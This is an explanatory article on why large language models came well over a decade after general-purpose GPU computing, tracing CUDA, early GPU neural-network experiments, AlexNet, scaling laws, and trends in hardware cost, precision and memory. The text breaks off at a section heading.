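# Why large AI models arrived so long after general-purpose GPU computing

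## The interval and the explanations offered for it

Large language models learn to predict text from very large collections of it. Companies train them on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations in parallel and were first designed to draw video games. Researchers could program GPUs for other purposes from about 2004, and this became much easier in 2007, when the chip maker Nvidia released a programming system called CUDA. But OpenAI did not release GPT-2, an early language model with more than a billion adjustable numbers, until 2019, and ChatGPT introduced the technology to the public at the end of 2022. Writers on the history of AI give different reasons for this gap.

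### Graphics chips

A personal computer's main processor, the CPU, works through its instructions largely in order. A three-dimensional game needs the same short calculation for every point on the screen, many times a second. A GPU therefore packs many small execution units onto one chip, and different units draw different areas of the picture at the same time, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains.

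Many scientific calculations repeat the same steps many times. In *Brook for GPUs*, Buck, Foley and colleagues (2004) extended the programming language C so that programmers could run such calculations on a graphics chip without dealing with many of the details of the hardware. They tested Brook on five applications, including two basic linear algebra operations, and measured speeds up to seven times those of a CPU.

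Nvidia followed in November 2006 by announcing its own system, CUDA (NVIDIA, 2006). It offered a C compiler for the GPU and a new chip design whose 128 processor cores could exchange data during a calculation. The company advertised speeds up to 100 times those of older approaches. Tim (2007) reported the first full version in *NVIDIA CUDA 1.0 released*, published on the hardware site Beyond3D on 25 June 2007. Some histories date CUDA from the announcement and others from the release, which changes every count below by about a year.

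### Neural networks and language models

A neural network consists of many simple mathematical functions, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted average of the numbers it receives and passes a result to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters, and they start out random. To teach a network to recognise handwritten digits, for example, a programmer feeds it images, compares its answers with the right ones, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the answer. Backpropagation is the standard way to find that direction. It starts at the last layer and works backwards, using each layer's result to calculate the result for the layer before it. After many thousands or millions of examples, the network becomes fairly accurate.

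Most of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which suits GPUs because many of the products and sums do not depend on each other. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, a CPU has dozens or at most a few hundred complex cores, while a modern GPU has many thousands of simpler ones.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. OpenAI trained its GPT-2 model on 40 gigabytes of internet text only to predict the next word from all the words before it, according to *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019). In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted about 16 billion words of web text into 23 billion tokens, or roughly 0.7 words per token.

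Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The model gives each token a probability before seeing it, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 13% every time would have a loss of about 2.

The word "large" has no official threshold. A common usage, followed here, is roughly a billion parameters or more.

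### The dates

| Date | Event | What it brought |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Brook | General programs on graphics chips, in an extension of C |
| Nov. 2006 to June 2007 | CUDA | Nvidia's own system for general programs on its GPUs |
| 2012 | AlexNet | An image-recognition network with 60 million parameters |
| June 2017 | Transformer | A network design that processes all positions of a training text in parallel |
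| Feb. 2019 | GPT-2 | A language model with 1.5 billion parameters |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | A language model with 175 billion parameters |
| Nov. 2022 | ChatGPT | A chatbot open to the public |
| 2025–26 | Agents | Language models that carry out tasks of many steps with software tools |

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced AlexNet, a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. It was trained on two GPUs, and its success turned the field towards neural networks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which was built for translation and trained faster than its rivals. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) traces the quick growth of transformer language models that followed, from 100 million parameters through 1.5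 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion to the 175 billion of GPT-3, which the paper introduced.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025), but the technology was a little older. OpenAI made the chatbot by further training a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished its main training early that year (OpenAI, 2022).

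The systems of 2026 are far beyond all of these. According to MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, computers have only in the last few years achieved two of the field's old ambitions, reasoning in natural language and passing the Turing test (conversing in writing so well that a judge takes the machine for a person). By October 2026 there was enough research on agents to fill a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

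How long the interval lasted depends on which events one picks. Subtracting calendar years gives the following.

| Years from | to GPT-2 (2019) | to GPT-3 (2020) | to ChatGPT (2022) | to the agents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brook (2004) | 15 | 16 | 18 | 22 |
| CUDA announced (2006) | 13 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| CUDA released (2007) | 12 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 7 | 8 | 10 | 14 |

The plural "decades" is accurate only in the last column, and only when counting from Brook or from the announcement of CUDA. NVIDIA marks 2026 as CUDA's twentieth year. The interval is thirteen to sixteen years if it ends at GPT-3, and fifteen to eighteen if it ends at ChatGPT. It also helps to divide the interval at AlexNet, because whatever explains the five years from CUDA's release to AlexNet may have little to do with the eight years from AlexNet to GPT-3.

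### How much computing a model takes

Most of the explanations turn on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. A short formula, which *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls the common approximation, gives the total:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. Kaplan and colleagues derived the factor of six by counting operations. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2N operations. Backpropagation takes about twice as many, or 4N. Training therefore requires about 6N operations per token, so C is about 6ND for D tokens.

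GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens:

C = 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues give a training compute of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, because they start from a slightly smaller parameter count of 174.6 billion. A machine running continuously at a million billion operations per second would need ten years to train GPT-3. MIT FutureTech estimates that a frontier model of 2026 takes around 10²⁶ FLOP, about three hundred times as much as GPT-3.

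The formula is approximate. It omits the step in which a transformer compares tokens with one another, which Brown and colleagues put at less than 10% of the total compute for models like theirs. Researchers also disagree about which parameters to count in N. Kaplan and colleagues excluded those that convert tokens and their positions into numbers, while later work included them, but the choice makes little difference at GPT-3's size.

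### What more computing buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its number of parameters and its amount of training data. Kaplan and colleagues found in January 2020 that loss falls smoothly as either grows, provided the other does not hold it back. The form in general use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 transformers, from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this curve to their losses:

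L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a writer can continue most sentences in several ways and no amount of training removes that uncertainty. The second term, A/N^a, is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as N grows. The third, B/D^b, is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b from experiments.

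The original estimates were faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the 2022 curve fitted them poorly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published constants made matters worse. Their corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

although the older numbers still circulate, for instance in *Agentic Large Language Models*.

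A model at the small end of the 2022 experiments, with 70 million parameters and 5 billion training tokens, takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. Its predicted loss is 1.82 + 0.90 + 0.59, or 3.31, which corresponds to a typical probability of just under 4% for the right token. GPT-3's parameter and token counts, which require 150,000 times as much computing, give a loss of 1.82 + 0.06 + 0.13, or 2.01, and a probability of 13%. The 2.01 figure is an illustration, not GPT-3's measured loss, since OpenAI used different text and the model is ten times larger than any in the fit.

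That ratio follows from the shape of the curve. Halving the parameter penalty takes about 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about 6.7 times as many tokens, so doing both takes about 49 times as much compute. The constants describe transformers trained with the methods of about 2022, and a worse design or a less efficient training method would need more compute to reach the same loss. Loss measures only prediction. Translation and question answering tend to improve as loss falls, but the formula does not cover them.

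### Five explanations

- *Weak hardware.* The GPUs of the 2000s were too slow, and computing cost too much, for anyone to train a model of GPT-3's size. MIT FutureTech takes this view over a much longer period, and argues that the efficiency of hardware has been the main limit on AI for seventy years.

- *Missing methods.* Researchers did not yet know how to train very large networks reliably, or how to design one that could process long texts in parallel. The blogger dynomight, writing about 2005, lists transformers, modern ways of splitting text into tokens, and the Adam algorithm for adjusting parameters among the things nobody had.

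- *Missing data.* Large networks need far more examples than researchers of the 2000s had collected, and much of the text that later models learned from was not yet online or in usable form. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the image collection behind AlexNet, recalled in an interview quoted by Understanding AI that researchers before it "did not believe in data."

- *Missing money and belief.* Larger models were possible earlier, but hardly anyone with a sufficient budget expected size alone to produce better results. On this account the missing piece was evidence that scale would pay, and Hoffmann and colleagues credit Kaplan and colleagues with first showing, in 2020, a predictable gain over many orders of magnitude.

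- *No delay at all.* Large models arrived roughly when the necessary computing became affordable, so the date of CUDA is simply the wrong place to start the clock. MIT FutureTech's estimates show what such a price fall looks like: a training run on the scale of 2026 would have cost about $12 billion on the leading supercomputer of 2012, and costs about $105 million now.

A hypothetical case separates these explanations fairly well. Suppose a laboratory in 2010 had received the complete design of GPT-3 and instructions for training it. If only the methods had been missing, the laboratory could now train the model. If the obstacle was data, its engineers would have too little text to train on, and if it was belief, they would have a workable plan that no one would fund. If the obstacle was hardware, they could not train the model even with the instructions. Someone who thinks there was no delay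 would agree about the hardware but say that waiting for cheaper chips should not count as one.

The causes may also depend on each other. MIT FutureTech argues that researchers with faster machines would have found the missing methods sooner, because they would have seen earlier which ideas worked. It also argues that the supply of digital text grew out of cheap computers and the internet. If so, any shortage of methods or data in 2010 was partly caused by a shortage of computing some years before.

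## Neural networks on early graphics chips, 2004 to 2012

By 2006, a graphics card that cost a few hundred dollars could reach more than 60 billion FLOP/s, far more than an ordinary CPU (Buck, 2006, *Stream computing on graphics hardware*). Running a neural network on such a card was hard because the chip accepted only instructions for drawing.

### Calculating with pixels

A three-dimensional game describes its scene as triangles, and the GPU works out the colour of every pixel inside each triangle. On the graphics cards of the early 2000s, programmers could write this colouring step themselves as a short program called a pixel shader. The chip runs the shader once for each pixel, and each run can only set the four numbers that make up that pixel's colour. A shader can read from several textures, the images that games wrap around objects, but it can't read what the chip is computing for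 other pixels. This restriction also makes the GPU fast, because the chip can process pixels in any order and many at once.

To add two tables of numbers, a programmer stored each table as a texture, told the GPU to draw a rectangle of the same size, and wrote a shader that set each pixel to the sum of the two matching entries.

A neuron's weighted sum is harder to compute this way because the addition has to combine values from different pixels. The multiplications fit the scheme, with one product per pixel. To add the products, the programmer drew a second, smaller picture in which each pixel was the sum of a few neighbouring pixels in the first, and repeated the process until one number remained. If each pass adds ten values, a neuron with 1,000 inputs needs three passes after the multiplication. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, needed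 about twenty different shaders to train a network with only two layers.

Buck wrote that this translation was difficult even for the most advanced graphics developers, and that it had held back the use of GPUs for other work. He had led the Brook project at Stanford to remove the difficulty. Its compiler turned programs written in Brook's version of C into textures and shaders. Buck and colleagues found that the compiled programs ran about as fast as GPU programs written by hand. But the chip still received graphical operations, so Brook programs were still subject to the limits of those operations.

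### Small gains before CUDA

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro to speed up a text detection system. A single neuron's weighted sum gives a GPU very little to do in parallel, so they combined the sums for many inputs into one large matrix multiplication, and the system ran 20 times faster. They called the result preliminary and left learning algorithms suited to GPUs for later work.

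A figure like this depends heavily on the CPU program used for comparison, as Steinkraus and his co-authors showed by testing two. Two of the three researchers worked at Microsoft, where training a handwriting recogniser took one to three weeks per language, and Buck had by then moved to Nvidia. They trained networks with one layer of hidden units, the neurons between input and output, on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They did this with a basic CPU program, with Intel's tuned library of matrix routines on the same CPU, and on an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra.

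| Hidden units | Basic CPU program, images per second | Tuned CPU library | Nvidia GPU | GPU compared with tuned CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 2.1 times faster | 1.3 times faster | 0.6 |
| 600 | 165 | 2.2 times faster | 2.3 times faster | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 2.2 times faster | 3.3 times faster | 1.5 |

The paper claims a speedup of more than three. The last column, which divides the GPU's figure by the tuned library's, shows a gain of about 1.5 at best, and the GPU was slower for the smallest network. The comparison favored Intel's library, which took full advantage of the way Intel's processors store data close to the arithmetic units. Nvidia and ATI had not published enough about their chips for anyone to do the same on a GPU.

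Precision was one of two further limits in the experiment. An ATI Radeon X800 trained the largest network seven times faster than the basic CPU program, but it calculated with 24-bit numbers, which hold 16 binary digits of precision, or a little under five decimal digits. Training changes each weight by tiny amounts, and at that precision, adding 0.000001 to a weight of 1 still gives 1, so the change is lost. The ATI card's networks made about twice as many errors as the CPU's, too many for a commercial product. The Nvidia card used 32-bit numbers and matched the CPU's accuracy.

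The other limit was the connection between the CPU and GPU, which carried about a gigabyte per second to the GPU and much less in the other direction. With N hidden units, each input number sent to the GPU was used in about 3N multiplications and additions, so a larger network gave the GPU more work per transfer. Steinkraus and colleagues put the minimum at about 300 hidden units. Below that, transfer time cancelled the benefit of the faster chip.

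The following year Microsoft researchers turned to convolutional networks, the type that later won the image-recognition contests. A convolutional network moves a small filter, for example 5 by 5 pixels, across the image and applies the same weights at every position, so it needs few parameters but a lot of arithmetic. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, copied the patches under the filter into the rows of a large table, which turned the convolution into one matrix multiplication. On a CPU with a good matrix library, this made their networks 2.4 to 3.0 times faster. Their GPU version, written in pixel shaders, was 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than the original CPU version, or about a third faster than the improved one.

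A laboratory that bought a graphics card in 2005 or 2006 thus gained only a little more than one that installed a better matrix library. General programs ran on GPUs from 2004, but the advantage for neural networks was so small that counting the delay from that year overstates how long researchers had useful hardware.

### What CUDA changed

With CUDA, programmers no longer had to express their computations as drawing images. The programmer writes an ordinary C function, called a kernel, and the GPU runs thousands of copies of it in parallel, each called a thread. Threads belong to blocks of up to 512, and each block runs on one of the chip's multiprocessors, which are small groups of cores with some memory of their own.

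Threads in the same block can exchange data through shared memory and wait for one another, which programs computing separate pixels could not do. To compute a neuron's weighted sum, each thread multiplies an input by its weight and writes the product to shared memory. Once all the threads have finished, a few of them add up the products. The whole sum takes one kernel instead of several passes over an image.

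Most of the early experiments used Nvidia's GTX 280 or a chip that closely resembled it. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) describe the GTX 280 in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*. It had 30 multiprocessors with 8 cores each. Each multiprocessor's shared memory delivered data about ten times as fast as the card's main memory but held only 16 kilobytes, less than a single 128 by 128 image in 32-bit numbers. Main memory was fast only when neighbouring threads read neighbouring locations. Good CUDA programs therefore consist largely of code arranged to load each piece of data once and use it many times. In *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, Scherer and Behnke (2009) used each loaded pixel 128 times.

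### The experiments of 2009

Raina and his co-authors worked at Stanford on deep belief networks, which learn patterns in unlabelled examples one layer at a time. Training these networks is hard to spread over many computers because each change to the weights depends on the one before it. Only the work within a single update can be done in parallel, which suits a GPU much better than a cluster. The published networks they looked up had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and they wanted networks with 100 million.

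They measured the time to process a million training examples on the GPU and on both CPU cores using a tuned matrix library. The GPU was 13 times faster for a layer with 0.6 million weights and 73 times faster for one with 45 million, cutting the time for the larger layer from about 35 hours to 29 minutes. A four-layer network with close to 100 million parameters took around a day to train on the GPU, compared with several weeks on the CPU.

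Part of the 73-fold speedup comes from the CPU's poor performance on large matrices. Between the second and third test sizes, the number of weights grew about ninefold, while the CPU's time grew 31-fold and the GPU's only 7.5-fold. But large networks were the goal, so the GPU's ability to keep its speed on them made it more useful than the average speedup suggests.

Raina and colleagues also reported that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, with only 0.5% of that time spent on arithmetic and the other 99.5% on transferring data. The 0.5% figure cannot be right. The multiplication needs about 2 billion operations, and finishing them in 0.1 milliseconds would take 20 trillion operations per second, about twenty times what the card could do. The arithmetic must have taken at least 2 milliseconds, or a tenth of the total. They were still right to reduce transfers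 by keeping the parameters on the card throughout training and sending the examples over in large batches.

They also pointed out that in language modelling and spelling correction, simple models had beaten more complex ones merely because the simple ones could learn from far more data. They expected that larger networks, or the same networks trained on more data, might bring similar gains.

Krizhevsky (2009), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, reported a larger speedup but a less impressive result. His network had one convolutional layer with 64 filters and sorted small colour photographs into ten classes. The convolutions ran 125 to 150 times faster than in his CPU version, and training took about 20 minutes. The network classified 58% of the test images correctly, compared with 65% for the best of his other methods. His conclusion opens with "It works!",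 and he gives the next step as networks with several convolutional layers.

Scherer and Behnke, in Bonn, built a deeper convolutional network on a GTX 285, which was slightly faster than the GTX 280. One training pass over a set of large test images took 34 milliseconds per image on the GPU and 3,752 milliseconds on the CPU. Across network sizes, the GPU was 95 to 115 times faster. But their CPU program used only one of the processor's four cores, and using all four could have reduced the GPU's advantage to between 24 and 29 times.

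Memory was already a constraint. A single training image could take up to 10 megabytes once the program had stored every layer's intermediate results, so the card's one gigabyte held only a few dozen images at a time. To save memory, Scherer and Behnke merged two kinds of layer that other groups kept separate. Their network had an error rate of 8.6% on NORB, a collection of stereo photographs of objects, compared with the 5.9% another group had reached five years earlier.

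In 2009 two groups had convolutional networks running on graphics chips about a hundred times faster than their CPU programs, but neither network matched the best existing method. The higher speed let researchers run more experiments in the same time, which they still needed to find out how many layers to build and how to train them.

In April 2009, almost two years after CUDA's release, Krizhevsky could find no other CUDA program for the kind of convolution he needed, though he had heard that students in California claimed a hundredfold speedup. Some of the delay between 2007 and 2012 was the time it took for a few people to try CUDA and write the basic routines.

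### Records on handwriting and small photographs

In 2010, results from IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, began to match the gains in speed. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether reading digits required increasingly complicated methods. They took the plainest kind of network, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and made it much bigger. Their largest had five hidden layers and 12 million weights.

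A network of that size can easily memorise 60,000 images instead of learning what digits look like. To prevent this, the group slightly rotated, stretched and distorted every image before each pass, so the network almost never trained on the same one twice. A GTX 280 ran the training routines 40 times faster than the CPU. The largest network trained for 114.5 hours, or nearly five days. At that ratio, it would have taken up to 190 days on the CPU.

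The largest network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. This was only four images better than the previous record of 0.39%, but the improvement over earlier plain networks was larger. One with a single hidden layer of 800 units had reached 0.70% in 2003. Size also helped, as a smaller network with 1.3 million weights in the same experiment had an error rate of 0.49%. The training method was ordinary backpropagation, with none of the preparatory steps that many researchers then thought deep networks needed. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms.

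The group then moved to convolutional networks. Several GPU versions already existed, including a general framework in *Performance and Scalability of GPU-Based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig, 2010), but most of the early ones hard-coded the network design to suit the hardware. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that let the group change the number of layers, the filter sizes and the connections, and so compare many designs.

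Newer chips made this easier. Nvidia's GTX 480 had a cache, a fast store that the chip manages automatically, and the same program ran two to three times faster on it than on a GTX 285. The programmers could let the cache do much of the data handling that others had written by hand. The program ran 10 times as fast as a compiled CPU program for small networks and 60 times as fast for the largest, which cut one pass through the training images from 35 hours to 35 minutes.

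The networks cut the record error rate on NORB from 2.87% to 2.53%, and on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, from 20.40% to 19.51%. On MNIST, the convolutional network matched the plain network's record of 0.35%.

On CIFAR-10, shifting the training images reduced errors more than enlarging the network did. A network with 100 filters per layer had an error rate of 28.9% when trained on unaltered images, and 20.3% when the images were shifted by up to 5% in random directions. Tripling the number of filters lowered the error rate by less than one further percentage point and took almost five times as long to train. Increasing the number to 400 brought no further improvement. More parameters helped little because there were only 50,000 training images.

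In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), several GPU-trained networks, each using differently prepared images, together beat every earlier method on MNIST. Contrary to some accounts, there were successful convolutional networks on GPUs before AlexNet, as Raschka points out in *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?*, and what was new about AlexNet was the scale of the problem.

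### AlexNet

Entrants in the ImageNet contest received about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The set had twenty times as many images as MNIST, and they were far more detailed. Krizhevsky, now working with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, used the photographs to train a network with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It had 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as a well-known document-reading network of 1998, and Understanding AI finds few other design differences between the two.

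Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on two GTX 580 cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network did not fit on one card, so they split each layer's filters evenly between the two and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers, which limited the data sent between them. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the images.

The contest counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the five that a program ranked as most probable. Krizhevsky and colleagues won in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Their accuracy of about 85% was ten points higher than that of the 2011 winner, which had barely improved on the 2010 winner.

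The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. A single network trained only on the contest data had an error rate of 18.2%. A version with half as many filters, which fit on one card instead of two, had an error rate 1.2 points higher. That would still have been well ahead of the runner-up, so a researcher with one gaming card and the right program could probably have won.

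Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the memory of current GPUs and by how long they were willing to train it. They expected results to improve simply with faster GPUs and bigger datasets. But they also said they could not have experimented with networks this large without a type of neuron that made training several times faster than the traditional type did. And the network's 60 million parameters would have been of little use without the million photographs used to train it. AlexNet's success therefore does not show the effect of the GPU alone, although the GPU was necessary.

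The paper does not give a training compute, but the length of the run allows an estimate. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* multiplies the number of cards by their peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, by the training time, and by the share of the peak that a real program achieves, which it assumes to be a third:

2 × (1.58 × 10¹²) × (5.5 × 86,400) × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The assumed share is the weak point of this estimate. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues) recommends 40% for models of this kind, which gives 6 × 10¹⁷.

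Counting operations provides a check that needs no such assumption. The layer sizes in the paper imply about 700 million connections between neurons. Each connection costs about six operations per training example, as each parameter of a language model does per token. For 90 passes through 1.2 million images, the total is

6 × (7 × 10⁸) × (90 × 1.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The two methods agree closely. The formula C = 6ND, with N as the 60 million parameters, would give a figure twelve times too low because a convolutional network applies each filter weight at many positions in the image.

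The largest digit-recognition network of 2010 took very roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP to train, counting six operations per weight update. Two years later, AlexNet took about fifty times as much, on two consumer cards instead of one. GPT-3 took over 600,000 times as much as AlexNet, which would take AlexNet's two cards about 9,500 years at the speed they reached in 2012.

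## Cheaper arithmetic, more memory and chips that work together

Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* that a single Nvidia V100, a datacentre GPU from 2017, would take about 288 years to train GPT-3. At that rate, a V100 is about 66 times as fast as one of the gaming cards used to train AlexNet. To finish in three months, a laboratory would still need more than a thousand V100s, with enough combined memory to hold the model and links fast enough to keep them all busy.

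### The price of arithmetic

The usual measure of price-performance is a chip's peak speed divided by its price. Using data on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, the research group Epoch AI estimated that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the 26 models commonly used for machine learning, the estimate was 2.07 years. With so few chips, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.1 years, and Epoch suspected that part of the difference came from researchers moving to better cards. At the 2.46-year rate, a dollar bought about 39 times as much speed in 2020, the year of GPT-3, as in 2007.

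Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected data on 102 chips released through 2025 and found that 32-bit speed per dollar grew by 31.3% a year. At that rate it doubles every 2.5 years, which is close to Epoch's figure, although they didn't adjust prices for inflation. Such figures leave out the cost of electricity, cooling and buildings, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes, and real programs reach only part of a chip's peak speed.

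The latest data show faster growth. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023 (plausible range 36% to 66%), which doubles performance per dollar every 1.7 years. Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This series counts bit-operations, so a 16-bit operation scores sixteen and a 4-bit operation scores four, and its growth rate is not directly comparable with the older ones.

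Laboratories did not get the full benefit of the long trend towards cheaper arithmetic, because they moved from gaming cards to much more expensive datacentre chips. Epoch AI puts the price of the GTX 580, the gaming card used to train AlexNet, at around $300 and that of the A100, a datacentre chip from 2020, at around $20,000. At peak speed, the GTX 580 delivered about 5 billion FLOP/s per dollar and the A100 about 16 billion, only a threefold gain even with the A100 in its fast 16-bit mode. Part of the higher price went to Nvidia's profit margin. The rest paid for features that gaming cards lacked in 2012, above all large memory and fast links to other chips.

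### Fewer bits per number

Computers store decimal numbers in a form like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for an exponent that sets the scale. The usual format for graphics and early neural networks has 32 bits. A 16-bit number takes half the memory and half the time to move, and the circuits that multiply it are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip.

Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic to its datacentre chips in 2016. A year later, its V100 chip introduced tensor cores, circuits built only to multiply and add small matrices. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In one cycle, a V100 tensor core multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added a third to the result. This took 64 multiplications and 64 additions, because each of the 16 entries in the final matrix needs four of each. The V100 reached about 16 trillion FLOP/s in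 ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and about 120 trillion with its tensor cores.

These gains came on top of the ordinary trend. According to Epoch AI, chip speed within a single number format has grown by about 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. In its data, switching from standard 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores makes chips about 11 times faster on average, equal to about eight years of ordinary progress. But chip designers can't repeat this step many times, because Nvidia's 2024 chips already handle 4-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to growth estimates that mix formats, since the number of bits can't keep halving.

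Researchers also had to learn how to train with so few digits. Rounding to 16 bits wipes out small changes to a weight, the same problem that had spoiled training on the ATI card of 2005. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, solved this by also keeping a 32-bit copy of every weight. The program rounds this copy to 16 bits for the heavy calculations, then applies the small changes to the 32-bit copy. When they left out the 32-bit copy, a Mandarin speech recogniser lost 80% of its accuracy relative to 32-bit training.

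Another difficulty was with gradients, the numbers that backpropagation produces to show how each weight should change. Many gradients are tiny, and 16-bit arithmetic turns anything below about 0.00000006 into zero. Narang and colleagues therefore multiplied the loss by a constant before backpropagation, which enlarged every gradient by the same factor, then divided the gradients by that constant before changing the weights. One object detector failed to train without this step, and a factor of 8 was enough to make it work. For some networks they also had to add up products in 32 bits, which tensor cores can do. With these changes, AlexNet classified 56.9% of its test images correctly, compared with 56.8% in 32-bit training.

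A later 16-bit format, bfloat16, gives more of its bits to the exponent. It covers the same range as a 32-bit number, so gradients do not need to be enlarged, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains.

### Memory and the speed of access to it

The table compares two gaming cards from the early experiments with two chips from the period of large language models. Speeds are peak figures from Epoch AI, in trillions of FLOP/s.

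| GPU | Released | Memory | 32-bit speed | 16-bit tensor-core speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 280 | 2008 | 1 GB | 0.62 | none |
| GTX 580 | 2010 | 3 GB | 1.58 | none |
| A100 | 2020 | 40 or 80 GB | 19 | 310 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 67 | 990 |

From the GTX 580 to the H100, the best available arithmetic speed rose more than 600-fold and memory size rose 27-fold. The rate at which the chip can read its memory rose only 17-fold, from 192 gigabytes per second to about 3,300. To stay busy, a GTX 580 had to perform about 33 operations for every 32-bit number it read, while an H100 has to perform about 600 for every 16-bit number. Multiplying large matrices keeps the chip busy because each entry is used in many products, but simpler steps leave most of it idle. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) also found that memory lagged, with its size and speed each doubling about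 every four years while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years.

Training a model takes far more memory than storing its parameters. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) lists what a GPU must store for each parameter when it trains in 16 bits with Adam, the most common method for adjusting parameters. Adam bases each adjustment on two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square.

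| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight in 16 bits | 2 |
| Gradient in 16 bits | 2 |
| Weight in 32 bits | 4 |
| Average of the gradient | 4 |
| Average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Training entirely in 32 bits also takes 16 bytes, because it needs only one copy of the weight but a larger gradient, so the figure applies to the older cards too.

At 16 bytes per parameter, a GTX 580 with 3 gigabytes could hold about 188 million parameters, and a GTX 280 about 63 million. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, needs 24 gigabytes, which would fill eight GTX 580s and leave no room for activations, the intermediate results that the program keeps for backpropagation. Rajbhandari and colleagues put GPT-2's activations at about 60 gigabytes when it trains on 32 texts of a thousand tokens at once. A program can discard most of them and recalculate them when needed, which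 cuts the requirement to about 8 gigabytes but increases the computing by a third. The total is then 32 gigabytes, or eleven GTX 580s.

Training GPT-3 takes 2.8 terabytes of memory before counting activations, which would fill 35 cards with 80 gigabytes each or more than 930 GTX 580s. Memory per dollar on Nvidia's datacentre chips grew by only about 9% a year in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, doubling roughly every eight years, so programmers had to spread models over many chips rather than wait for cheaper memory.

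### Dividing the work

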